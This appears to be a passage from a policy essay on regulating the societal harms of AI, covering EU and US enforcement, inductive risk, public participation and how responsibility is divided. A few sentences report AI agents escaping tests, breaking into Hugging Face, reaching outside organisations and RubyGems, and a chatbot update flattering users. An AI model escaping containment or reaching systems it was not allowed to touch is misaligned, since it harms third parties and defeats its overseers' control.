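The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, takes a broader view of systemic risk. Article 34 covers illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. These risks can come from how a service is designed or used, even without an unusually capable model, so the DSA is well suited to harms that build up from millions of ordinary interactions.

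These duties apply to services that the European Commission designates as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026), such a service must assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo an independent audit every year and give vetted researchers access to internal data.

The company again makes the first assessment and pays for the audit, so the auditor has some of the same reasons to be lenient as in other private arrangements. Access for researchers is more unusual. They apply to a public authority instead of the company, and they must be independent of commercial interests and be studying systemic risks in the EU. The authority can then require the company to provide the data. An evaluator studying whether a platform's recommendations narrowed what people read could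 get evidence that the company would not have published.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. That brought the number of designated services to 28, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The three new services must comply by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million.

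It is not clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the duties as applying to the search function, and many conversations involve no search. The Next Web gives the example of a teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot. This dependence is not a systemic risk under the AI Act, nor is it clearly a search risk under the DSA. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher whose analysis appears in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), reads the DSA more broadly. She regards it as the main law for risks that arise from ChatGPT's design and use, including risks to children, and the AI Act as the law for the underlying model. She wants the teams enforcing the two laws to connect their risk assessments.

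The Commission has some precedents for a broad reading. It has pursued Meta under the DSA over addictive design aimed at children, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation into X concerning its AI tool, Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on X. But these cases involve platforms, so they don't settle what a search engine must assess.

The table compares the European rules.

| Rules | What they cover | Who assesses first | What public authorities add |
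|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic risk | The most capable general-purpose models | Developer | AI Office can demand documents, test models and order a recall; fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, high-risk uses (mostly from December 2027) | Uses such as hiring | Usually the developer | National authorities check compliance, or the AI Office for some systems |
| DSA | Very large platforms and search engines | Company, then an auditor it pays | Commission can investigate and impose fines of up to 6% of turnover; authorities can require data for researchers |

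### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

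The requests covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. If the answers on monitoring are detailed, they could show which companies look for slow harms. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, thinks information requests are only a first step and cannot enforce the Act by themselves (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

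The disagreement is mainly about models that cause damage before release. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The Commission maintains that a developer's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher, points out that the AI Act is built like a product law, with duties that depend on placing something on the market. The New York Times reported that the Act generally exempts testing before release, according to a summary in Uuk's newsletter.

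Companies have also failed to give the regulator required reports. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

All these incidents were break-ins whose victims could see that something had happened. They were a reasonable place for a new regulator to start, but they are little evidence of how the AI Office would handle a harm that left no trace in anyone's computer system.

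### Consumer protection in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, and California's two audit laws do not require any company to be audited. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has instead used an older law that bans unfair or deceptive business practices. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, on 14 October 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes public concern about advanced models as the background to the demands.

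Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the Axios report, which quotes an anonymous source for these details. The request for marketing materials makes sense because a deception case involves comparing what a company told people with what it knew. If a company advertised its chatbot as impartial while its own tests showed that it flattered users, the FTC could act even if no user had noticed.

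The FTC can act against an unfair practice even if the company has made no false claim. Congress has defined an unfair practice as one that causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC accepted that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. Users can hardly avoid a harm they cannot detect, so the invisibility that prevents them from complaining could strengthen the FTC's case.

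The same test excludes many harms. In the 1980 statement, the FTC also said that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, which would complicate a case about flattery or loneliness. The injury must fall on consumers, which would be hard to show for readers whose books have become more alike or citizens whose election suffered from other people's use of chatbots. Congress has also forbidden the FTC to rely mainly on public policy when it declares a practice unfair, so damage to democracy or equality could support a case but could not be its main basis.

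The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of this general ban. It tends to seek an order requiring the company to change, and can pursue penalties if the company disobeys.

The FTC does have one power well suited to assessing societal harm, the power to order companies to answer questions for a study of their industry even when it suspects none of them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots to explain, among other things, how they measure harm to children and teenagers. The answers could let the FTC compare companies in a way that outside evaluators cannot.

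According to Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create a specialist regulator, a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year would cost at most about $91 million, a small fraction of the largest fine Alphabet could face in Europe.

### Too few people, and too slow?

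The EU unit with the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The New York Times counted about 40 in the AI safety unit in September. The unit has more than 30 companies to question, so it would have little more than one official per company even if it did nothing else. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030. The Omnibus added to the AI Office's work by making it responsible for AI products whose developer also built the underlying model, and for AI within very large platforms and search engines.

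National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission their main contact for enforcing the AI Act, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. These authorities will have to supervise most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, so the delay to December 2027 may at least give them time to prepare.

Regulators can bring in outside experts when they lack expertise. The AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and can appoint outsiders to test a model. However, Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. Most of them specialise in testing models, so the Commission may have more trouble finding people who can measure how a chatbot affects public debate. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* also raises the question of how the Commission will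 develop methods to apply the DSA to a service as unusual as ChatGPT.

Critics are also right that regulators are slow. Vermeulen and Lemoine first argued in 2023 that ChatGPT should be designated as a search engine, three years before the Commission designated it. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million for X in December 2025, came two years after it opened the case. In that time a developer can release several generations of models. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin whom Soares interviewed, notes that a company facing a ban can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model.

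Speed matters less for some societal harms than for a hacking agent. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days of the complaints, without waiting for any regulator. A hiring tool that has disadvantaged one group by a few percentage points for years faces no such pressure, and a two-year investigation could still do much good. Christoph also believes that platforms took the DSA more seriously once the Commission began opening cases, well before it fined anyone, but he gives no measurements of how their behaviour changed.

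### Industry influence and political pressure

A regulator is "captured" when it starts to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. The AI Office spent its first year working with developers and others on the Code of Practice, and it has promised signatories more trust and fewer information requests. It can also close a case by accepting binding commitments from a company instead of finding that it did wrong. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

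None of this proves regulatory capture. Officials need to talk to developers to understand what they are regulating, and a binding commitment may protect people sooner than a long dispute. A captured regulator probably would not have rejected the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered, as the AI Office did. But outsiders will struggle to judge whether the office is too lenient if they cannot see what companies tell it. Smuha's procedural rights would help, because campaigners could obtain the documents and challenge the decision in court.

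Elected governments can put more pressure on a regulator than companies do. The New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act, and that the Commission's leaders were undecided about regulating more heavily, given the costs if other countries did not follow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, has called its enforcement inadequate.

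Politicians can also weaken a regulator by removing the standard it measures against, as the proposal to rescind the American guidelines on selection rates would do. Employers' hiring tools would not change, but agencies would lose an agreed way to judge when a difference in selection rates is large enough to need an explanation.

An independent monitoring body could make it harder for a government to drop a rule, because the government would also have to suppress published figures. But governments can also cut such a body's budget. Spreading the work between several authorities gives some protection. In the Facebook case, for example, campaigners complained to an equality body when no AI regulator was involved.

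### National limits

An order from the AI Office applies only to the EU market. If the Office recalled a model, the developer could still offer it elsewhere and use it internally. The size of the market still gives the EU influence over foreign companies, since few would give up 159 million users. Some companies cooperate less than others. Meta, for example, had not signed the Code of Practice when Christoph wrote in May 2026. Not signing exposed it to more questions but did not exempt it from the law.

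Societal harms cross borders more easily than enforcement does. A chatbot that makes people's writing more alike will do so in every country that shares a language, and voters can read propaganda generated abroad. Smuha adds that even within the EU, governments that have signed up to the same values interpret them differently, which makes common rules on democracy or the rule of law hard to agree on.

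Finland and Norway have led a proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed it. The EU supports the idea, while the United States opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. Such a body could compare evidence from many countries, but it would need a government with the necessary legal power to make a company hand over its records.

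## Who decides what counts as a harm?

A regulator that obtained every record it asked for would still have to decide which effects to treat as harms. When Doshi and Hauser gave writers story ideas from AI, readers liked the stories more, but the stories became more alike. A researcher with enough stories can measure how much more alike they became, but it takes a value judgment to decide whether the loss of variety is bad and whether better stories make up for it. Two people could accept every figure in the experiment and still disagree, because one cares more about what each reader enjoys and the other about the range of what a culture produces.

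Experts settle questions of fact much better than questions of value. If a statistician miscalculates how similar the stories are, a colleague can repeat the work on new stories and show her the mistake. There is no similar test of the claim that variety matters more than enjoyment. A philosopher or a judge has the skill to show that someone who holds this view is inconsistent or has overlooked a consequence, but their training gives their own preferences no more weight than a reader's.

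### Values inside the measurements

Evaluators make value judgements before they have any results, for example when they choose what to measure. Experts therefore can't just measure the effects of AI and leave all the judging to the public. The actuaries who judged the American hospital program by its cost predictions were in effect treating patients who had received little care as patients who needed little, though probably none of them thought of this as a moral choice.

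Evaluators also have to decide how much evidence to demand. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from the evidence. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence is never conclusive, so scientists must judge whether it is strong enough to accept a hypothesis. He argued that this judgment should depend on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

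Suppose an employer has 500 applicants from each of two groups, and its hiring tool advances 12% of one group and 9% of the other. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms, an investigator would catch about 34 of every 100 such employers and wrongly flag 5 of every 100 whose tools were fair. If she relaxed the limit to 20%, she would catch about 61 and wrongly flag 20.

The looser standard therefore catches 27 more of every 100 biased tools but wrongly accuses 15 more of every 100 fair ones. If half of all tools are biased, it is better as long as missing a biased tool is more than about 0.6 times as bad as accusing a fair one. If only a tenth are biased, missing a biased tool would have to be about five times as bad, because there are nine fair tools for every biased one. Statistical methods can be used to estimate the error rates and perhaps the share of biased tools, but not how bad one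 mistake is relative to the other, and an investigator who uses 5% out of habit makes that judgment without noticing.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and leave the decision to others. This is good advice for evaluators, who can publish the gap in interview rates and its margin of error instead of declaring a tool "biased" or "fair".

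But it doesn't remove every value judgement, because some come earlier. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas describes how pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin and disagreed about how many showed tumours. A cautious regulator and a chemical company might prefer to classify the borderline slides differently. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues had to define "severe" before they could count conversations with severe potential for harm, and a stricter definition would have given a lower rate. Evaluators can at least publish such definitions so that people with other values can redo the count.

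### Should experts have the last word?

Supporters of expert authority can argue that if facts and values are hard to separate, the best judges are the people who understand what depends on each technical choice. Other people often get the facts wrong, as the participants who called a flattering chatbot "objective" did, and a judgement based on a factual mistake deserves less weight. There are also too many small decisions for the public to make them all.

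Majorities can also be unfair. If a hiring tool favours nine-tenths of applicants over the rest, most applicants might vote to keep it. This is a serious objection to deciding by opinion poll, but the usual remedy is an anti-discrimination law applied by a court, which doesn't require giving AI experts the last word.

One argument against expert authority is that experts bring their own values to the choice of definitions and thresholds, and those values are not typical of the public. Times Higher Education's *Science too driven by political causes, third of UK voters fear* reports British research which found that scientists' views and values do not represent the wider public's and lean further to the left.

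AI specialists can also have a personal stake in the answer. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public. They found that 31% of the practitioners thought companies should be able to train AI on copyrighted material without the owner's explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. The respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through mailing lists and Reddit, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is very large. Practitioners may know better what harm a ban on such training would do, but some of that harm would fall on them, through slower research and less successful products.

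### What sheep farmers and AIDS activists knew

Experts do not always have the best grasp of the facts either. In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The government stopped farmers there from moving or slaughtering their sheep, and expected to lift the ban after three weeks. Its scientists had assumed that the soil would bind the caesium, as clay does. But the soil of the hills was acidic and peaty, so plants kept absorbing the caesium and sheep kept eating the plants. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

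The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers for *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). He describes an experiment in which scientists spread a mineral on plots of land to test whether it would absorb the caesium, and fenced sheep into each plot. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would not thrive in a pen, which would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason. They also advised farmers to keep sheep in the less contaminated valleys for longer, although the farmers knew there was not enough grass there. The farmers' knowledge had limits, since correcting the mistake about the soil required radiation measurements.

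American AIDS activists went further and learned the experts' own subject, as the sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995). In the 1980s, researchers wanted trials with strict rules, such as excluding patients who took other medicines. Activists knew that some patients secretly took other drugs anyway, and that some shared their pills so that nobody would get only a placebo. The activists taught themselves virology and statistics, and argued that looser rules would produce more reliable results because patients would have less reason to cheat. Many researchers came to agree, and activists won seats on the committees that planned government trials.

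Part of that dispute was about inductive risk. Regulators feared approving an ineffective drug, while dying patients feared waiting years for an effective one. The patients had the stronger claim to say how bad the wait was, but it still mattered whether the drugs worked. After early drugs disappointed, one activist group asked regulators in 1994 to demand more evidence before approving a new one.

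In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans replied to such studies. They argued that the Cumbrian farmers were experts on sheep, though without certificates, and that their example gives no special authority to people who have never kept sheep. Nor does every belief based on experience amount to expertise. A parent whose child shows signs of autism soon after a vaccination cannot tell from that one case whether the vaccine was the cause, and large studies have found that vaccines do not cause autism.

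A useful test of people's authority on a harm is whether they would have learned from experience if they were wrong. A farmer who pens hill sheep soon sees them lose weight. A Persian speaker can tell immediately that a translation has turned condolences into congratulations, and everyday auditing works best on faults like this. A rejected job applicant gets no such feedback about a hiring tool, so she can speak with authority about how rejection affects her but not about whether the tool is biased.

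### Where experts and the public disagree

The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares two 2024 surveys, one of 5,410 American adults and one of 1,013 AI experts. The experts had written papers or given talks for AI conferences.

| | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
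| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Very worried about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Very worried about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |

The public has not become more hopeful as it has used AI more. In February 2026, when about half of American adults used chatbots, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 40% expected a negative one. Experts are not all hopeful either. Loakman and Lin found that 46% of the practitioners they surveyed thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 83% of their public sample.

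One explanation is that the public would agree with the experts if it knew more. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, offer a way to examine this. They asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts to rate possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs, for risk, benefit and overall value. On scales from −100 to +100, experts gave an average overall value of −4.0 and the public −19.7. The researchers then worked out how closely people's ratings of benefit and risk predicted their overall verdicts:

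experts: overall value = −10.1 + 0.62 × benefit − 0.20 × risk

public: overall value = −3.6 + 0.70 × benefit − 0.36 × risk

Experts and the public reached different overall verdicts mainly because they rated the benefits and risks differently. Brauner and colleagues stress that experts gave benefits about three times as much weight as risks, while the public gave them about twice as much, but this explains little of the gap. The public's average ratings were −5.2 for benefit and 34.7 for risk. Putting these into the experts' formula gives about −20, almost exactly the public's own verdict.

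Better information may not resolve this disagreement, because people rated benefit on a scale from "useless" to "useful", and what someone finds useful depends on what she wants. Knowledge also doesn't reliably make people less worried. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. The experts in their own study thought it more likely than the public did that AI would favour certain groups of people.

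Experts also disagree with one another, so an expert panel's verdict could depend on who appointed it. In the Pew survey, 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies.

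#### What polls can settle

Polls can establish what people want, and they show fairly clear support for regulating AI. In the spring 2026 Carnegie California survey, cited by Lost Coast Outpost, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced AI models. The previous edition, by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), surveyed 1,601 adults and found only a small difference between the parties on the need for safety guardrails. Nationally, 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, as do majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

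These results are good evidence that voters want rules. They also give Californians a reason to ask why the state's two new audit laws require no company to have its AI tested. But public support for testing doesn't establish which harms the tests should cover or what result should keep a model off the market. Support for rules also doesn't imply trust in the people who would write them. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

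A poll also can't measure a harm. The finding that 64% expected fewer jobs is evidence of anxiety about work, which matters in itself, but employment records are much better evidence of what is happening to jobs. And most people in a national sample have not been harmed by the particular system being assessed.

### Giving the public a part in the judgement

People who are likely to suffer a harm can help to design the tests for it. In *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."*, Gadiraju and colleagues (2023) asked 56 people with disabilities to question a chatbot and discuss its answers in small groups. The participants rarely called an answer offensive, but they objected to subtler stereotypes, such as presenting disabled people as inspiring examples. A test for insults alone would have missed these. Such a group can tell evaluators what to look for, but it is too small to show how common the problem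 is, and its members cannot speak for all disabled people. A developer that chooses the participants can also avoid its harshest critics.

Karine Gentelet, a Canadian social scientist, wants people to be able to report harms themselves, without waiting for an evaluator to ask. In *Needed*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology (2024), she objects that governments plan for the harms they expect but have no early warning system for the ones people experience. She gives the example of tools that predict how pupils will perform. Rural pupils in Brazil may be less fluent in the official language and have fewer teachers and materials, but there is too little data on them, so the average hides their needs.

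Gentelet proposes giving officials such as Canada's privacy commissioner stronger powers to audit the data behind government AI systems and require impact assessments. She also wants ordinary people to be able to challenge algorithms in court, a proposal similar to Smuha's procedural rights. Stronger powers for officials are more promising for hidden harms, because an official with access to the data could investigate a suspicion that a citizen could not prove, whereas court cases mainly help people who already know that something has happened to them.

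When people tell Gentelet that they feel unqualified to ask about AI, she replies that nobody needs a mechanic's training to understand that being run over by a car would be terrible. This is a strong argument for letting non-experts judge how bad a harm is. It is a weaker argument that they will notice the harm, since people generally know when a car has hit them, and Gentelet accepts that harms from AI will be subtler.

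#### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, a group chosen largely by lot hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations. This addresses one weakness of polls, which record what people think before they have heard the arguments. The EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss technical university, held an assembly in November 2025 and described it in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland and received 734 replies. Of the people who replied, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and the organisers chose 40 of them by a lottery weighted to make the group resemble the population.

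Weighting the lottery partly corrected the imbalance among volunteers. University graduates were 44% of those who replied, 49% of volunteers and 38% of the final group. People on the political right were 11% of those who replied, 7% of volunteers and 8% of the final group. But no lottery among volunteers can fully correct for the nine in ten people who never replied, some of whom may have felt they knew too little about AI.

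The assembly made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans, and help for people who have to change careers. It also called for long-term research funding, which could benefit an institution like its host. However, a separate association, Demoscan, designed the process.

Proposals this broad show people's priorities but would not help an investigator decide whether a hiring tool is acceptable. Organisers could ask an assembly a narrower question, such as how many fair employers an investigator may wrongly flag to catch one more biased tool. Experts could explain the error rates, and the members would decide how to weigh wrongly flagging a fair employer against missing a biased tool. A narrower subject has worked in Ireland, where a jury of 24 people spent the last months of 2024 on AI in health care alone and recommended strong regulation, according to The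 Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In December 2025, as RTÉ reported, an Irish parliamentary committee called for a full citizens' assembly on AI, and it repeated the call in June 2026.

#### Did anyone act on the results?

California ran a larger and more open exercise in 2026. Its digital democracy programme, Engaged California, invited every resident to answer a questionnaire about how AI could affect jobs and work. The questionnaire was open from 7 May to 2 July, and small group discussions followed, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Officials said they would use the answers to develop an action plan on AI, according to Route Fifty's *California’s ‘digital democracy’ initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy* (2026).

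The state published the results on 13 October. The three themes with the most support were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. These themes go well beyond the workplace, so participants evidently used the open questions to raise their own concerns. One participant suggested testing models for bias before release.

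There is little sign so far that the exercise changed anything. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that the recommendations "will help guide policy decisions", but mentions no decision that resulted from them. Governor Newsom had signed the two audit laws five weeks earlier. In November, the state published recommendations for mandatory independent testing. These fit what residents had asked for, but they came from an expert group Newsom had appointed.

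An open questionnaire also attracts people who already care about the subject. It is easier to manipulate than a lottery by post, since one person with a chatbot could write hundreds of plausible answers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that AI can distort public participation or fake it.

A California bill, AB 2103, addressed some of these weaknesses. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would bar outside funders from choosing the topics. The state would also have to report each year on who took part, what they recommended and what happened to the previous year's recommendations.

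## How should responsibility be divided among users, developers and institutions?

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) argue that few people are ever in a position to examine an AI system, decide whether it deserves their trust, and then use it or leave it alone. They write that the general public "are not users of AI; they are subject to AI". Yet researchers who study trust in AI often picture someone making this choice.

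Assessment by individuals "simply does not scale", as Knowles and Richards put it. For example, to trust a hiring tool for good reasons, a job applicant would have to judge whether the tool screening her works and whether its makers are honest, weigh the risk, and act on her conclusion. But she may not know that the employer uses such a tool, and she can refuse it only by not applying, which does the developer no harm. Even an expert could not keep up, because knowledge of one AI system would be of little help in assessing the next.

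People already rely on many things they can't check. Few passengers inspect an aircraft, but most believe that someone competent does and that an airline would face consequences for ignoring the inspector. Knowles and Richards want trust in AI to work the same way. It would rest on an institution, by which they mean the whole system of rules and enforcement, not the companies that operate within it. That system needs agreed definitions of terms such as "fair", visible penalties, and officials with the power to impose them.

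Developers would document how they built and tested each system, and expert auditors would check the documents. Decisions about particular systems would build up into something like case law. The public would not need to read any of this. Knowles and Richards even think that explaining an AI system's inner workings to the public could reduce trust, by implying that people have to check the system for themselves. Anyone could still challenge a system in court, and these lawsuits would help establish the norms.

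The argument about scale is strong. Knowles and Richards also claim that people distrust AI because they see no enforced rules, not because they don't understand the technology. This claim is plausible, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test it.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* considers people who choose to use an AI system. It distinguishes trusting an assistant to be competent from trusting that the assistant and its developer are on the user's side. For example, a user might believe that her assistant books holidays to suit her, when its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay. Good design and honest company practices can prevent some misplaced trust, and users have to take less on faith when developers publish evidence for their claims. But the paper concludes that outside bodies must also hold developers to account, because companies have competing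 commercial aims and no single developer can deal with effects such as widespread job losses.

Both works therefore rely on outsiders for enforcement, although Richards was at IBM and most contributors to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* were at Google. But *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* expresses the hope that users will learn how far to trust a particular product, while Knowles and Richards think the public does not need to trust any particular AI system. The first view suits a regular user, who can learn that her assistant is bad at booking trains, and the second suits a rejected applicant, who learns nothing about the tool that rejected her.

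### Can enforcement win trust that AI does not deserve?

Duenser and Douglas call trust that relies on rules and formal controls "procedural trust". A company earns this trust by announcing that it complies with the rules. The announcement can mislead people even when an inspector has approved the company's compliance. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants with the European CE safety mark while filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone. A German certification body had approved its quality system, but the inspectors announced their visits in advance, and staff hid the evidence. High-risk AI systems will carry the CE mark too, and the developer of a hiring tool will normally carry out its own assessment before applying the mark.

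People can also trust an honest inspection more than they should. Suppose one in ten hiring tools has the bias described earlier, and an auditor checks each tool at one employer with 500 applicants from each group. The audit catches about 34% of the biased tools and wrongly flags 5% of the fair ones. Among the tools that pass, about 7% are still biased, compared with 10% before the audit. If the auditor pools the records of four such employers, only about 1.5% of the tools that pass are biased, but the certificate would look the same as one based on a single employer.

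Knowles and Richards advise institutions to publicise their control over AI and to celebrate the removal of bad systems. An agency could do both while missing most of the bad systems. They answer that trying to earn trust forces an organisation to become more trustworthy. That works only if people eventually find out when their trust was misplaced, and they often don't find out when the harms are hidden.

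Testing AI auditors would help. In 2015, undercover American investigators got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported. Passengers could see the screening but not how often it failed. A regulator could similarly give auditors some hiring tools with a known bias and publish how many they identified as biased.

### Principles for assigning duties

If users can't do the assessing, there are several reasonable ways to choose who should, and they don't always pick the same actor.

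Responsibility could fall on whoever knows most. The developer knows how it trained the hiring tool and may see applications to thousands of employers, while an employer knows whom it interviewed and hired. Neither has all the information, and a company that is responsible only for problems it knows about has a reason not to look for them. Companies should therefore also be responsible for problems they could find with reasonable effort.

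In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a developer could remove a tool's bias for $2 million, while 500 employers would each spend $20,000 to correct for it. Together the employers would spend $10 million, so on this principle the developer should fix it. The combined burden also matters when deciding whether to leave chatbots' faults to users. Checking one conversation might take only a minute, but if there were 100 million conversations a day, users would spend about 1.7 million hours daily checking them.

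It seems fair that whoever profits from a risky activity should pay for the damage it causes. This principle supports charging developers and employers for an assessment, but not letting them carry it out, because the same profit gives them a reason to prefer one result. It also gives no guidance when somebody releases a model for free.

Only some actors have the authority to decide on other people's behalf. Legislatures and courts have it even when they know much less about a hiring tool than its developer does.

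For the hiring tool, the principles of knowledge, cost and profit all favor making the developer mainly responsible, while authority favors giving responsibility to others. No single actor satisfies all four principles, but the principles conflict less if each governs a different part of the work. Knowledge matters most for measuring a harm and finding its cause, cost for fixing it, profit for deciding who pays, and authority for judging whether the harm is acceptable.

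The developer still has a conflict of interest, because it knows most about the cause of a harm and has the most to lose from revealing it. The law can deal with this by requiring the developer to disclose its evidence and leaving the conclusion to someone else.

### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to say who is responsible for it, even with full information. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government officials, each of whom may have made a small and defensible contribution to a terrible policy.

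AI professionals describe something similar. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 44 of them in 2021 and 2023, 13 twice. One, who sold AI tools for customer service, described systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits" for which nobody was fully accountable. Others held developers responsible because only they understood how a system worked. Some blamed whoever applied the technology, but the most common answer was to blame the data. One man had served on an international organisation's AI ethics committee that broke up without agreeing on any standard, partly because members were frustrated that they couldn't make the AI itself a moral agent.

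The interviewees were not a representative sample, but their answers show how easily people can shift responsibility to someone or something else. Duenser and Douglas warn that treating an AI system as ethically responsible lets its developers avoid accountability. Blaming the data has much the same effect, because it ignores the people who chose the data.

A lawsuit over hiring software from the American company Workday shows why responsibility can be hard to divide. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday told the court that two companies had built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. A bias could come from either builder's data, an employer's settings, or a combination that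 nobody tested.

Someone has to be responsible for the whole system, because checking each part separately is not enough. Knowles and Richards point out that a system with a biased component can still be fair if people correct for the bias, and that a sound component does not guarantee a trustworthy system.

When many people and companies contribute to an AI system, blame is harder to assign than duties. To blame someone for a biased tool, a court must reconstruct who did what. A legislature can decide in advance that the developer must test the tool and the employer must monitor its results, so a regulator need only check whether each did so. The law can also make several companies jointly liable, so that an injured person can claim the full amount from any of them and the companies must settle their shares among themselves.

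### Would markets and lawsuits be enough?

Someone who distrusts regulators can argue that informed choice, competition and liability already divide responsibility better than officials could. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that when enough buyers compare products, competition also protects buyers who don't, because sellers often can't tell the two groups apart. Many buyers of AI are also large organisations. An employer that could lose a discrimination case has a reason to ask for test results before it buys a hiring tool, and can pay someone to read them. Companies can also respond to customers faster than to any regulator, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

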